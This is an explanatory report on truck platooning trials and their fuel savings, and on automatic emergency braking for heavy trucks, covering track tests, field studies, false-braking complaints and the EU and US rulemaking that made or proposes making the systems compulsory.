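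The streamlined trailers had side skirts (panels along the underside) and boat tails (tapered extensions at the back). These devices saved 7.1 percent of fuel on trucks driving alone. Combined with platooning at 17 metres, they saved 14.2 percent compared with trucks pulling ordinary trailers alone. The published summary calls the combination synergistic, meaning that it saved more than the sum of the two separate savings. The evidence for that is weak, because the separate savings add up to 13.3 percent and the 0.9-point difference is smaller than the margin of error.

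The 14 percent figure has also been quoted without its context. *Partial Automation for Truck Platooning* (Shladover, Lu and colleagues, 2019), the federal summary of the project, reports an average saving of 5 percent for standard trailers and says the saving reached 14 percent when aerodynamic devices were added. About half of the 14 percent comes from equipment that a truck can use without a platoon.

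### Why the results differ

Gap length explains part of the range in savings, since Energy ITS's saving halved as the gap grew from 4.7 to 20 metres. Beyond about 20 metres, savings level off. With standard trailers, the Canadian platoon saved 5.2 percent at gaps of 26, 35 and 44 metres.

Truck weight affects the percentage of fuel saved about as much as the simple power calculation predicts. Reducing the weight from 29 tonnes to 14 should raise the percentage saved by about a quarter, and in the Canadian tests it rose from 6.2 to 7.8. The effect of speed was too small to detect in those tests. The platoon saved 6.6 percent at 55 mph and 6.2 percent at 65 mph, although theory predicts slightly less at the lower speed.

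Truck shape seems to matter most at very short gaps. Browand and colleagues expected large savings at 3 to 4 metres, based on their wind-tunnel tests, but the trucks on the runway saved much less. The wind-tunnel models had flat fronts like those of European trucks, whereas the Freightliners had long bonnets that put the windscreen about 1.6 metres behind the bumper. Most of the cab therefore stayed farther from the trailer ahead than the models had.

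The team also considered sideways offset. With people steering, the trucks wandered about half a metre from side to side, which exposes part of the follower's front to faster air. Earlier wind-tunnel work with misaligned vehicles suggested that this was too small to account for the shortfall. A crosswind has a similar effect because it blows the wake to one side. In a wind-tunnel test of three model minivans almost touching, a 10-degree crosswind reduced the average drag saving only from 42 to 39 percent. The wake has more room to drift when the gap is longer, so trucks 15 or 20 metres apart may be more sensitive to crosswinds.

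Short gaps also make engine cooling harder. In the slower air that reduces a follower's drag, less air flows through its radiator, and if the engine gets too hot, the fan has to run. In the worked example, a fan drawing 18 kilowatts would cancel the benefit of a 20 percent cut in drag. A follower's fuel savings can therefore depend on weather, load and fan design as well as aerodynamics.

The baseline may matter more than any of these. The Canadian baseline was trucks driving a mile apart on an empty track, in undisturbed air. On a busy highway, a truck already gets some shelter from the vehicles ahead. An official at the federal highway agency told the 2021 evaluators that pairs of trucks already commonly drive close together without automation.

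In the Canadian test, standard-trailer platoons got most of their fuel saving at a distance many drivers would keep without a computer. They saved 5.2 percent at 44 metres, which is 1.5 seconds at 65 mph, and 6.2 percent at 17 metres, or 0.6 seconds. Trucks that would have followed each other at 1.5 seconds anyway therefore saved about one percentage point more by closing up, which is within the margin of error. With streamlined trailers, the extra saving was 1.8 points. McAuliffe and colleagues concluded that the true value of platooning depends on what trucks already save in ordinary traffic, which their test did not measure.

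### Convoys on public roads

Germany's KONVOI project, which ran from 2005 to 2009, tested a platoon of four trucks on public motorways. A person drove the first truck and computers controlled the other three. The platoon covered more than 3,000 kilometres (1,864 miles). Despite a police escort, other vehicles cut in 15 times, or about once every 200 kilometres, and each time the trucks opened the gap automatically. According to the Federal Highway Administration's evaluation, the platoon was less fuel-efficient on public roads than on the test track. Trucks lose the savings from close following while they are separated, and they burn extra fuel when they speed up to rejoin the platoon.

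The European Commission funded SARTRE (Safe Road Trains for the Environment) from 2009 to 2012, with Volvo as a partner. The group had trucks platooning by 2010 and showed them on public highways by 2012. Neither project covered a wide variety of roads and weather, and American officials considered European trucks and controls too different from American ones for the tests to settle the question for the United States.

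The best-known demonstration was the European Truck Platooning Challenge of April 2016, which the Dutch government organised during the Netherlands' presidency of the Council of the European Union. Six manufacturers (DAF, Daimler, Iveco, MAN, Scania and Volvo) each drove their own platoon on public roads to the port of Rotterdam, some of them across several borders. The event tested whether national authorities would grant permits and whether the trucks could complete the journeys in ordinary traffic. It was not a controlled fuel trial, so it could not show how much diesel platooning saved, and it did not show whether trucks of different makes could platoon together.

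PATH's American demonstrations had similar limits. In March 2017, three trucks drove 48 feet apart at 55 mph on a freeway near the Port of Los Angeles, while other vehicles deliberately cut in to show how the system would respond. Similar demonstrations took place in San Jose in 2016 and northern Virginia in September 2017.

The North American Council for Freight Efficiency, which studies fuel-saving technology for the trucking industry, tried to allow for real conditions. It estimated that two trucks 40 to 50 feet apart would probably cut their combined fuel use by close to 4 percent, as the trade magazine Today's Trucking reported in *Will truck platooning save fuel in the real world?* That is a little over half of what the three-truck Canadian platoon saved on the track. Measurements from commercial freight service came later.

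### What the federal research bought

By 2018, the Federal Highway Administration had funded two main truck platooning projects, PATH's and Auburn's, with about $1.64 million each. It added $186,000 for more track tests at Auburn, and project partners contributed about $940,000. The Volpe Center, the transportation department's research centre, reviewed the results in 2021.

The projects were credited with filling gaps in what engineers knew about fuel, traffic, drivers and the business case. Before 2013, no one had shown the savings with American trucks under realistic conditions. The research led to further work, including studies of bridges and drivers' behaviour and a trial in freight service.

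In a survey by the American Transportation Research Institute, an industry research body, 62 percent of respondents thought drivers were unlikely to use platooning. Auburn's team studied real truck movements on a 300-mile stretch of road and estimated that trucks could find a partner 30 to 45 percent of the time, with platoons lasting for 55 to 75 percent of the stretch.

If the first figure is the share of trucks that could join a platoon, these trucks together would drive only about 17 to 34 percent of their miles in one. A 7 percent saving while platooning would then come to about 1 to 2.4 percent over the whole stretch. The estimate leaves out any fuel or time drivers would use to catch up with a partner.

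The evaluators' favourable verdict on value for money deserves little weight. Of the 13 people they interviewed, five worked for the agency, one for another part of the federal transport administration, and seven on the projects themselves. All agreed that the benefits outweighed the costs, though one was unsure about the return on investment. The evaluators interviewed no hauliers from outside the projects.

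Opinions differed on how well the agency had shared its results. One official said the agency had heavily edited 13 or 14 technical reports but never published them, and others mentioned the cost of publication and the need to protect companies' secrets. Secrecy also affected the research, because Peloton supplied Auburn with its platooning software without revealing how it worked. When the company left the project, Auburn had to write its own software, which took extra time and money but gave the university a system it could examine and adjust.

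The evaluators called the effect on commercial development "mixed or limited". A truck maker that had taken part told them it was not pursuing platooning in the United States because too few customers wanted it. The evaluators recommended that the agency check periodically whether the technology would be economically viable. The National Academies also reviewed the programme and found relatively few tangible outcomes, but credited it with producing open data that other researchers could use.

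## Automatic emergency braking on heavy trucks: how it works and what it prevents

Automatic braking reached ordinary trucks while platoons were still in trials. In 2007 the brake supplier Meritor WABCO released OnGuard, which monitors the road ahead of a single truck and needs no radio link. According to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, the version sold from 2013 could use up to half of the truck's braking capability. A later version reacted to stationary objects and could sometimes brake fully. OnGuard's main rivals are Bendix's Wingman Fusion and Daimler's Detroit Assurance. The makers call these products collision "mitigation" systems because they can't promise to avoid every crash.

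### From detection to full braking

Suppose a loaded tractor-trailer is travelling at 65 mph, its driver has looked away, and a car has stopped in the lane ahead. Radar in the truck's front bumper detects the car, with help from a camera on newer trucks. In Overdrive's *Avoiding ‘false alerts’*, Andersky of Bendix put the radar's range at 500 to 600 feet (about 150 to 180 metres), which the truck covers in five or six seconds.

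The computer divides the gap to the vehicle ahead by the speed at which it is closing to get the time to collision, the seconds left before impact if neither vehicle changes speed. As that number falls, the system steps up its response. NHTSA reviewed Bendix and Meritor systems for a 2017 study and found that both began with a sound and a dashboard light. They then cut engine power and applied the engine retarder, which uses the engine to slow the truck, and finally applied the wheel brakes. For Daimler's trucks, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026) lists a warning, partial braking and full braking.

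The formula for stopping distance given earlier also shows how soon full braking must start. To avoid a vehicle that is stopped or moving at a steady speed, the truck needs a gap of about ½·c·t + c²/(2a), where c is the closing speed, t the time the air pressure takes to rise, and a the deceleration. Dividing by c turns that gap into a time to collision:

T = t/2 + c/(2a)

The table uses a pressure rise of 0.45 seconds throughout. Ordinary brakes are those of a tractor that just meets the federal 250-foot limit.

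| Situation | Closing speed | Deceleration | Latest time to collision for braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, car stopped | 25 mph | Ordinary brakes (0.52 g) | 1.3 s |
| 65 mph, car doing 35 mph | 30 mph | Ordinary brakes (0.52 g) | 1.5 s |
| 65 mph, car stopped | 65 mph | Ordinary brakes (0.52 g) | 3.1 s |
| 65 mph, car stopped | 65 mph | Worn brakes (295-foot stop) | 3.6 s |
| 65 mph, car stopped | 65 mph | Early AEB system (0.35 g) | 4.5 s |

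The air lag adds only about a fifth of a second. Brake strength matters much more, and a system tuned for good brakes would act half a second too late on a truck with worn ones.

Braking too late to avoid a crash can still make it less severe. If the truck in the third row starts full braking two seconds before impact, it hits the car at about 40 mph, with 37 percent of its original kinetic energy. A study that counts only avoided crashes would miss this benefit.

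NHTSA's first track tests found no discernible difference between lightly and fully loaded trucks, probably because the early systems braked gently. Production systems of the time commanded at most 0.35 g of deceleration, which a loaded truck with sound brakes can achieve. Weight, heat and wear have more effect on a modern system that uses the brakes' full capacity.

Automatic emergency braking has two functions. Crash-imminent braking applies the brakes when the driver has not, and dynamic brake support adds force when the driver brakes too weakly. In NHTSA's research procedure for dynamic brake support, a truck approaches a stopped car at 40 km/h (25 mph). When the truck is 1.51 seconds from impact, about 17 metres away, the tester presses the pedal hard enough for a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared. At that rate the truck needs 21 metres to stop and would hit the car at roughly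 17 km/h. To prevent the collision, the system has to raise the deceleration to at least 3.7 metres per second squared.

Hard braking can make a truck skid or jackknife. Daimler and Bendix both told NHTSA that they would fit AEB only to vehicles with electronic stability control (ESC), which brakes individual wheels to keep a truck from skidding or rolling over.

### Why stopped vehicles are harder

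A moving truck closes on a stopped car at the truck's own speed, as it does on a road sign, a bridge or a steel plate in the road. It closes on a moving car at a different speed, which is enough to identify the car as traffic. Andersky explained that radar is good at finding metal objects but can't tell what they are. On a rising road, a sign mounted on an overpass can look to the radar like something in the lane.

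Early systems avoided many false alarms by ignoring any object that was already stationary when it came into radar range. They could still brake for a car that the radar had tracked while it was moving, but not for vehicles already stopped at the tail of a traffic jam, where the closing speed is greatest.

A 2012 University of Michigan simulation, which NHTSA and WABCO supported, tested three automatic braking systems by fitting each in turn to every tractor-semitrailer. According to NHTSA and FMCSA, the production system of the day, which ignored fixed objects and braked at up to 0.35 g, cut deaths in the relevant crashes by 24 percent in the simulation. A version that braked at about 0.3 g for fixed objects and up to 0.6 g for others cut them by 44 percent, and one that used 0.6 g for both cut them by 57 percent.

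Newer systems add a camera, which can recognise the back of a vehicle. In its service instructions for Wingman Fusion, Bendix warns that the truck gives only an alert when the system can't confirm that a stationary object is a vehicle. The object's angle, shape, size, lane position and when it comes into view can all prevent confirmation, and low light can limit the camera.

### What the track tests found

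NHTSA has run trucks at dummy cars on test tracks since the early systems appeared, and published its first results in 2016.

| Tests | Vehicles | Stopped car ahead | Slower car ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Three tractors and a coach, built 2006–2012 | No automatic braking | All avoided a car doing 16 km/h from 40 km/h |
| Phase II | Four tractors, built 2006–2016 | Only the 2016 tractor could be tested; it braked from 40 km/h, but not always in time | All braked, with some collisions |
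| 2017–2018 | Three single-unit trucks, built 2016–2018 | At least one avoided every collision from 40 km/h | Fewer collisions than in Phase II |
| 2021 | One Freightliner Cascadia tractor | Avoided nearly all collisions from 40 to 85 km/h | Avoided most collisions from up to 90 km/h |

The Cascadia hit the stopped car at 20, 25, 30 and 35 km/h, though it slowed measurably each time. It avoided the car at every test speed from 40 to 85 km/h (25 to 53 mph), then hit it again at 90 and 95 km/h. In repeat runs, it failed once in ten at 40 km/h and once in four at both 80 and 85 km/h. NHTSA concluded that good performance at one speed does not guarantee good performance at another.

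A car that brakes a short distance ahead is also hard to avoid, because the truck has little room to stop. In Phase II, most runs ended in a collision when the truck and car were both travelling at 55 km/h, 23 metres apart. At 50 km/h, the Cascadia hit the car in four of five runs at a gap of 18 metres, but in none at 21 metres or more. At 80 km/h, it avoided the car at every gap tested, down to 23 metres.

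NHTSA used test results from four vehicles to estimate how many crashes AEB would prevent, treating the share of runs without contact as the share of crashes prevented. For trucks above 26,000 pounds, its combined estimate was that AEB would prevent 38.5 percent of crashes into stopped vehicles and 49.2 percent of crashes into slower or braking ones.

Those figures could understate the benefit, because runs in which the truck lost most of its speed before hitting the car count for nothing. They could also overstate it, because the tests took place in daylight on dry, straight track, with a tester holding the truck in the centre of the lane. Most crashes in which a heavy vehicle runs into the one ahead do happen in dry conditions (85 percent) and on straight roads (99 percent), so the lack of tests in darkness is a larger omission. *An Evaluation of the Performance of the Bendix Wingman Fusion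 G1* (2024) extended testing to night and rain for one 2017 Kenworth, and *Evaluation of Heavy-Vehicle Collision Warning Interfaces* (Tidwell, Soccolich and Hanowski, 2026) studied how drivers respond to warnings at night. Neither was designed to measure crash rates on the road.

Two engineers who reviewed 29 real injury and fatal crashes for NHTSA's 2017 study reached a similar range. After weighting, they judged that either a warning or automatic braking would probably have prevented the crash in 50 percent of cases, and only the warning in another 23 percent. In 21 percent, neither would have helped.

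### Crash rates on the road

The largest comparison of real crash rates comes from IIHS, the insurers' research institute. Teoh (2021), in *Effectiveness of front crash prevention systems...*, used in-cab and road video from SmartDrive Systems, a fleet-camera company, to study the heaviest class of truck on limited-access highways from 2017 to 2019. The data covered 62 carriers and, according to AutoVision News, about 2,000 crashes over two billion miles.

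Trucks with forward collision warning (FCW) had 22 percent fewer crashes per mile than trucks with neither FCW nor automatic emergency braking (AEB), and trucks with AEB had 12 percent fewer, according to IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (2020). The institute estimated that the two systems could prevent more than two in five crashes in which a large truck rear-ends another vehicle. Trucks that crashed after a system intervened had slowed by more than half, on average, between the intervention and the impact.

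AEB systems also warn the driver, so it is strange that in trucks they reduced crashes less than warnings alone did. Teoh told FleetOwner that in passenger cars, AEB cut such crashes by 50 percent and warnings cut them by 27 percent. The most likely explanations for the truck result are chance and differences between the fleets.

The study's main weakness is that fleets differ. Teoh noted that many larger fleets had been buying the technology. A company that buys collision systems may also hire more carefully, coach its drivers and replace its trucks sooner, all of which lower its crash rate.

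The size of the overall drop also suggests that something besides the warning helped lower the crash rate. If a warning prevents only front-to-rear crashes, and about two in five of those, these crashes must make up about half of the total to produce a 22 percent drop. Nationally, they are 11 percent of police-reported heavy-vehicle crashes. The share must be higher on limited-access highways, but unless it is close to half, the warning cannot account for the whole drop. The sample also contained few severe crashes, and NHTSA considered it too unrepresentative to use in its own benefit estimates. The study is good evidence that the systems help, but its estimates of how much are less reliable.

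In a study for NHTSA, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute put cameras and recorders in 150 tractor-trailers that already had OnGuard or Bendix systems and followed them for a year of ordinary freight work (Grove, Atwood and colleagues, 2016, *Field study of heavy-vehicle crash avoidance systems*). Transport Topics reported that, in more than 3 million miles, the researchers found no crashes of the kind these systems are meant to prevent.

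That result is weak evidence that the system prevents crashes. Heavy vehicles as a whole have about 60,000 such crashes a year in about 300 billion miles, or one every 5 million miles. At that rate, a fleet with no collision system would have a better than even chance of going 3 million miles without one.

In 84 percent of the AEB activations examined in the study, the driver had reacted before the alert. In 13 percent the driver responded to the alert, and in 3 percent the driver did not respond at all. The system's value therefore lay in the small share of cases where the driver had not already reacted. Drivers' behaviour hardly changed over the year, so there was no obvious sign that they had come to rely on the system. But the study had no control group, and the two systems had different settings.

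A follow-up study, described by Svenson (2025) in *NHTSA Heavy Vehicle Crash Avoidance Research*, covered newer systems that can brake for stationary objects. The study's 150 drivers drove 117 trucks from five companies a total of 1,889,797 miles. The systems reacted to something ahead 236,665 times, about once every eight miles, and to lane position 40,869 times. Combined, that is one activation every 6.8 miles, compared with one every 3.4 miles in the first study. If both studies counted activations the same way, the newer systems interrupt drivers about half as often. Svenson did not report how many activations were false.

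### Braking for nothing

Virginia Tech's researchers sorted activations into three groups, defined in *Using Naturalistic Data to Evaluate Heavy Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems Performance* by Svenson, Grove and colleagues: imminent (a real and immediate conflict), advisory (a possible threat) and false (no potential threat). The systems activated 885,000 times, too many to review, so the team sampled 6,000 activations, 264 of which were automatic braking. False braking events were much shorter, on average, than other braking events. Drivers still responded to more than half of them, and showed frustration in 11 percent of false activations, the highest rate for any kind.

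In May 2023, NHTSA opened a defect inquiry into the 2017–2022 Freightliner Cascadia after 18 complaints of braking with nothing in the way. The inquiry covered about 250,000 trucks and at that stage involved no known crashes. Trucking Dive reported that several drivers said the truck would slam on its brakes at random, and some said it happened as they approached bridges and overhead signs. Overdrive's *AEBs ready for prime time* contrasted the complaints with the government's plan to require AEB on new heavy trucks.

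The numbers grew after NHTSA obtained the manufacturer's files. In October 2025 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it can seek a recall. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) lists 347 separate reports, about one for every 720 trucks. Of these, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a fatality, although the same document gives the total number of deaths as zero. Daimler replied that the vast majority of false activations were very brief and slowed the truck by five miles per hour.

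Failure rates seem to depend on the system's design. All three versions of Daimler's own Detroit Assurance had similar failure rates, while OnGuard, fitted to the same models in the same years, had a significantly lower one. Since the trucks were alike, the difference probably comes from how each system distinguishes real objects from false detections.

In April 2026 NHTSA asked Daimler for the stored record of each braking event, including the truck's speed and any overpass or construction plate nearby. It also asked about interference from other vehicles' radar and how a driver can override the brakes. Daimler had until June to answer, but NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline to 13 July for the questions about how the company had guarded against false braking during development and what it thought had gone wrong. Three years after the first complaints, the agency had not closed the inquiry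 or announced a recall.

NHTSA's track tests checked for false braking by driving trucks over a steel trench plate, the kind used to cover roadworks. In Phase I, one tractor sounded a needless warning on every run, but no tractor braked. Phase II added a drive between two parked cars, which caused no false alarms in the two tractors tested. One vehicle reacted inconsistently to the plate. Daimler objected that a trench plate does not represent real driving, The Columbian reported. The complaints about bridges and signs give the objection some support, since neither test includes an overhead object.

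AEB appears to prevent far more crashes than its false activations cause. The field study's trucks averaged about 20,000 miles a year, which is low for long-distance freight. If the 250,000 trucks under investigation drove no more than that, they would cover 5 billion miles a year and, at the national rate, run into the vehicle ahead about 1,000 times without AEB. Preventing two in five would avoid 400 crashes a year, compared with 24 crash reports over the whole life of these trucks. The comparison is rough because many false activations go unreported, and a driver hit from behind after one may not know what caused it. But under-reporting would have to be enormous to reverse the result. The IIHS figures also count crashes of every type, so any that false braking caused in those fleets should already have reduced the measured benefit.

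Drivers still have a fair complaint about AEB. Most people killed in truck crashes are in other vehicles, but the truck driver has to handle a 36-tonne vehicle when it brakes for no reason in traffic. In preliminary answers from NHTSA's newer field study, only about half of drivers agreed at least slightly that AEB is beneficial and helps them avoid a crash. Training and consistent controls might help, and FMCSA (2020) recommended that the industry develop training standards and guidance on consistent controls.

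### AEB inside a platoon

A system based on time to collision would not react to a platoon in steady driving. Two trucks at the same speed have no closing speed, so the time to collision is infinite even at a gap of 15 metres. A warning based on following distance, however, would sound continuously at a gap of half a second.

AEB designed for open-road driving acts too late to protect a truck that follows this closely. Suppose the leader brakes from 65 mph as hard as a tractor that just meets the federal limit, and the follower has ordinary AEB but no radio link. If the AEB applies full braking when the time to collision falls to two seconds, it acts 1.1 seconds after the leader. Allowing for the lag in the air brakes, the follower then hits the leader at about 16 mph, barely slower than the human driver in the earlier example (17 mph).

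If automatic emergency braking were made more sensitive, a truck following half a second behind the leader would brake hard for speed changes that the platoon's own controller could absorb. The system would have to treat almost any slowing by the leader as an emergency.

V2V radio removes most of the conflict. With equal brakes and a delay of a tenth of a second, the closing speed stays at about half a metre per second and the time to collision never falls below 20 seconds, so the AEB does not activate. If the follower's brakes are weaker than the leader's, the time to collision eventually falls to the danger level, but by then the follower is already at full braking, which AEB cannot increase.

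In a platoon, the following truck's AEB still has to handle a lost radio link or a car that cuts into the gap. The car may be only a few metres ahead of the truck, and braking fully could create an emergency for the truck behind. The KONVOI trucks widened the gap instead.

False braking is also more serious in a platoon. If the lead truck brakes for an overhead sign, the radio passes the command on and every truck brakes in a busy lane. If the second truck brakes falsely, the third needs a signal from the second. If followers receive data only from the leader, the third truck has to detect the braking by radar.

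A developer could program the follower's AEB to ignore the leader while the radio link is working, and to resume normal operation if the link fails or the radar detects something between the trucks. The 2023 US proposal would complicate this, because it would require AEB to be on whenever a truck is operating. Outsiders have had little chance to check what companies chose, and Peloton didn't tell even its testers at Auburn how its software worked.

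The other solution is to leave AEB unchanged and follow from further back. With no radio link, NHTSA's Cascadia avoided a braking car from 50 km/h at a following gap of 1.5 seconds but usually hit it at 1.3 seconds. From 80 km/h, it avoided the car with a gap of about one second. In the Canadian tests, platoons with standard trailers kept most of their fuel saving even at 1.5 seconds.

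## Making emergency braking compulsory, 2009 to 2026

Since November 2015, manufacturers have had to fit automatic emergency braking (AEB) to every new heavy truck they sell in the European Union, with a few exemptions. In the United States, buyers can still choose whether to have it. Congress ordered a rule in 2021 and the two road-safety agencies proposed one in 2023, but they had not finished it by early December 2026.

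### Europe's rule, in stages

In 2009, EU lawmakers passed Regulation 661/2009, which required automatic emergency braking on buses and trucks above 3.5 tonnes. The requirement applied to newly approved models from November 2013 and to all new vehicles two years later. The technology was young, and the first tests were easy. A heavy truck driving at 80 km/h (50 mph) towards a stopped car had to slow by at least 10 km/h before hitting it, and had to avoid hitting a car moving at 32 km/h. A second stage, from 2016 for new models and 2018 for all new vehicles, doubled the required speed reduction to 20 km/h and lowered the moving car's speed to 12 km/h. UN Regulation 131, which countries outside the EU can also adopt, contains the same tests.

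The rule required a truck approaching a stopped car at 80 km/h to slow only to 60 km/h, at which speed it still hits the car with 56 percent of its original kinetic energy. The same truck had to slow by 68 km/h to avoid a car moving at 12 km/h, so its brakes could clearly do much better than the stopped-car target required. That target was probably lenient because radar has trouble with stationary objects. Even so, the vehicles in NHTSA's first track tests could not meet it, as none of them braked for a stopped car.

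A 2022 revision of UN Regulation 131 made it much stricter. It requires trucks to avoid hitting a stopped car over a range of speeds and adds a pedestrian to the tests. NHTSA and FMCSA noted in 2023 that Asian countries had also adopted or were considering AEB rules for heavy vehicles.

### The American route to a proposal

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and recommends changes but cannot impose them. In a letter supporting the 2023 proposal, NTSB (2023) traced its campaign to 1995, when it asked the Department of Transportation to test collision warnings in truck fleets. In 1999 it closed that request as "unacceptable action" because of a lack of progress. In 2001 it asked NHTSA to set standards for collision warnings and require them on all new commercial vehicles. After a motorcoach ran into an overturned tractor-semitrailer near Osseo, Wisconsin, in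 2005, the NTSB repeated the 2001 request and also asked NHTSA to study automatic braking and require it if it worked.

By 2015 NTSB had given up on those requests too, citing a decade of inaction. It judged the technology mature in a new report and asked 31 makers of cars, trucks and motorcoaches to fit AEB as standard.

In October 2015, NHTSA granted a petition from four safety groups, including the Truck Safety Coalition and Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, asking it to require warnings and automatic braking on all trucks and buses of 10,000 pounds or more. The decision committed NHTSA to begin the rulemaking process but set no date for finishing.

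In March 2016, 20 carmakers voluntarily pledged to make low-speed automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all their vehicles. They met the last target, for vehicles between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds, in 2026, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). Truck makers never made a similar pledge, so the voluntary commitment stops at 10,000 pounds, where the proposed truck rule would begin.

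In November 2021, Congress passed an infrastructure law that gave the Department of Transportation two years to require AEB on vehicles that already had to have electronic stability control (ESC), mainly tractors and large buses above 26,000 pounds. Trucking companies would have to keep the system on whenever the vehicle was operating. The department also had to review the AEB systems already on the road, ask drivers about malfunctions and unwarranted braking, and deal with any deficiencies if practicable.

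NHTSA and FMCSA published their joint proposal on 6 July 2023, four months before the deadline for a final rule, and took comments until 5 September. They missed the deadline.

### What a truck would have to do

The proposal goes further than Congress ordered. It covers nearly all vehicles above 10,000 pounds, including delivery vans, utility trucks and school buses, but leaves out trailers and the few vehicles exempt from federal brake standards. It would also extend the ESC requirement to the lighter part of this group, because no manufacturer offered automatic braking on a vehicle without ESC. These lighter vehicles would not have to pass a track test for ESC. NHTSA wanted to spare small manufacturers the cost, and its existing test, designed for heavier trucks and run at under 30 mph, had not triggered ESC in the lighter vehicles the agency tried.

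Above 10 km/h (6 mph), the truck would have to warn the driver of an imminent collision by sound and light, and brake by itself if necessary. NHTSA would test this with a dummy car made of vinyl-covered foam, which rides on a low robotic platform and comes apart when a truck hits it. The truck, loaded to its maximum weight, would have to avoid touching the dummy in three situations.

| Car ahead | Truck's speed, driver does nothing | Truck's speed, with some pedal braking |
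|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 10–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Starts at the truck's speed, then brakes at 0.3–0.4 g | 50 or 80 km/h | 50 or 80 km/h |

In the tests with pedal braking, a robot presses the brake pedal one second after the warning, hard enough to slow the truck at 0.3 g. This checks that the system still adds braking force when the driver is already braking.

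In the test where the car ahead brakes, the truck starts 21 to 40 metres behind it at 50 km/h, or 28 to 40 metres behind it at 80 km/h. NHTSA chose the shortest gaps so that trucks would not need better brakes than existing standards require. At 80 km/h, a car braking at 0.4 g stops in about 63 metres, so a truck 28 metres behind it has 91 metres in which to stop. A truck that only just meets the 310-foot stopping-distance limit for the heaviest tractors brakes at about 0.41 g and needs 61 metres. The remaining 30 metres give it about 1.3 seconds to detect the braking and get air to the brakes, which is enough for a good system but not for a slow one.

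NHTSA limited its AEB tests to 80 km/h when the driver does not brake, because a complete failure at higher speed would endanger the testers and wreck the equipment. About 89 percent of fatal crashes in which a heavy vehicle runs into the one ahead happen above 80 km/h. About 40 percent of those happen below 100 km/h, so roughly half of all these fatal crashes happen at speeds higher than any test. AEB would still have to work at those speeds, but NHTSA would not measure how well.

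The tests would also take place in daylight, on a dry, straight and level track. NHTSA defended testing in daylight by citing crash data in which 87 percent of these crashes happen by day. Darkness can degrade the sensors, though, and the agency had no data on how much worse AEB performs at night or in the wet.

NHTSA thought at least some recent trucks could meet the proposed requirements at the speeds specified. Within the proposed range, the 2021 Cascadia it tested had avoided a stopped car only from 40 km/h upwards, while a 2021 Ram 550, a much lighter truck, avoided it at every speed from 10 to 40 km/h. Together, the two trucks covered the range, but that is weaker evidence than one truck passing every test, particularly since the Cascadia's results varied between repeat runs.

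### Plates, parked cars and false braking

Two more tests would check that a truck doesn't brake unnecessarily. In one, it drives at 80 km/h over a steel trench plate 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick. NHTSA chose the plate because it was the only one of eight harmless situations in earlier tests that had caused false braking. In the other, the truck drives at the same speed between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart. UN Regulation 131 has a similar parked-car test at 50 km/h.

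A truck can pass both tests and still brake a little. The limit is a peak deceleration of 0.25 g if the driver is not braking, and 0.45 g if the robot is already slowing the truck at 0.3 g. NHTSA considered 0.25 g too mild to cause rear-end crashes. At that rate, a truck loses five miles per hour in about 0.9 seconds. Daimler had described most of the false activations in its trucks as brief events that slowed them by about five miles per hour, and some of those could fall within the limit.

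The conditions for all the tests also exclude overhead signs, bridges and gantries, since these could interfere with detection. Some Cascadia drivers blamed these same objects for false braking. NHTSA acknowledged that the two tests set only a baseline, and expected manufacturers to go beyond it because customers dislike false alarms. The complaints about the Cascadia suggest that this incentive hasn't been enough.

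The agency suggested two other approaches that could supplement or replace the tests. Manufacturers could document how they designed their software to avoid false braking, as makers of aircraft engines and medical devices must document their design process. Or trucks could record each automatic braking event that cut speed by more than 20 km/h, with its location, the reason it ended and an image from the camera.

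The recording would give investigators much better evidence than drivers' memories, but the threshold is too high to catch events that slow the truck by only five miles per hour. In another part of the proposal, NHTSA considered having each truck log at least its last three activations of any size, or all those from its last three trips, which would capture many of these smaller events.

### No off switch, and a duty to maintain

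Drivers who distrust an emergency braking system will want to turn it off. The proposed standard does not mention an off switch, and NHTSA usually treats that omission as a ban. Its lighting standard does not mention a switch either, and the agency interprets it as forbidding one that disables the brake lights. When NHTSA wants to allow a switch, it writes one into the standard, as it did for stability control in cars.

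NHTSA recognised that some truck drivers would have good reason to turn AEB off. A snowplough blade can block the sensor, and a logging truck may work where the system is useless. NHTSA asked whether to permit a switch that resets to "on" at each start or works only at certain speeds. Any switch that is easy to use would reduce the safety benefit, and the 2021 law requires AEB to be in use whenever a truck it covers is operating. NHTSA therefore has little room to allow a general off switch on long-distance tractors, but more on the lighter trucks that the law does not cover.

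FMCSA's half of the proposal would require trucking companies to keep AEB and ESC working for the life of the vehicle, with regular inspection and repair. The truck would have to show a warning whenever a fault, or snow or dirt on a sensor, stopped the system from meeting the standard. After a January 2020 crash in Mt. Pleasant Township, Pennsylvania, NTSB found that one truck had run for six months with its collision-avoidance system not working because a sensor was out of alignment.

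According to Land Line's *FMCSA, NHTSA announce proposal to require AEBs on heavy vehicles*, the proposal would give vehicles above 26,000 pounds three years after the final rule to comply, lighter vehicles four, and small manufacturers an extra year. Each deadline would fall on the first 1 September after that period. Existing trucks would not need a retrofit, because the agencies found it difficult and expensive to add AEB to so many different designs. The benefits would therefore come only as new trucks replaced old ones.

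### Who would benefit, and at what cost

The agencies estimated that the rule would prevent 19,118 crashes, 8,814 injuries and 155 deaths a year once every vehicle had the equipment. Stability control accounts for 15 percent of the prevented crashes but 32 percent of the prevented deaths, because it prevents rollovers and skids, which are more often fatal. All of its benefit comes from vehicles of 26,000 pounds or less, since tractors are already required to have it. The following breakdown separates the agencies' totals on that basis.

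| Source of benefit | Crashes prevented a year | Deaths prevented a year |
|---|---|---|
| AEB on vehicles above 26,000 pounds | 5,691 | 40 |
| AEB on vehicles of 10,001–26,000 pounds | 10,533 | 66 |
| ESC on vehicles of 10,001–26,000 pounds | 2,894 | 49 |
| Total | 19,118 | 155 |

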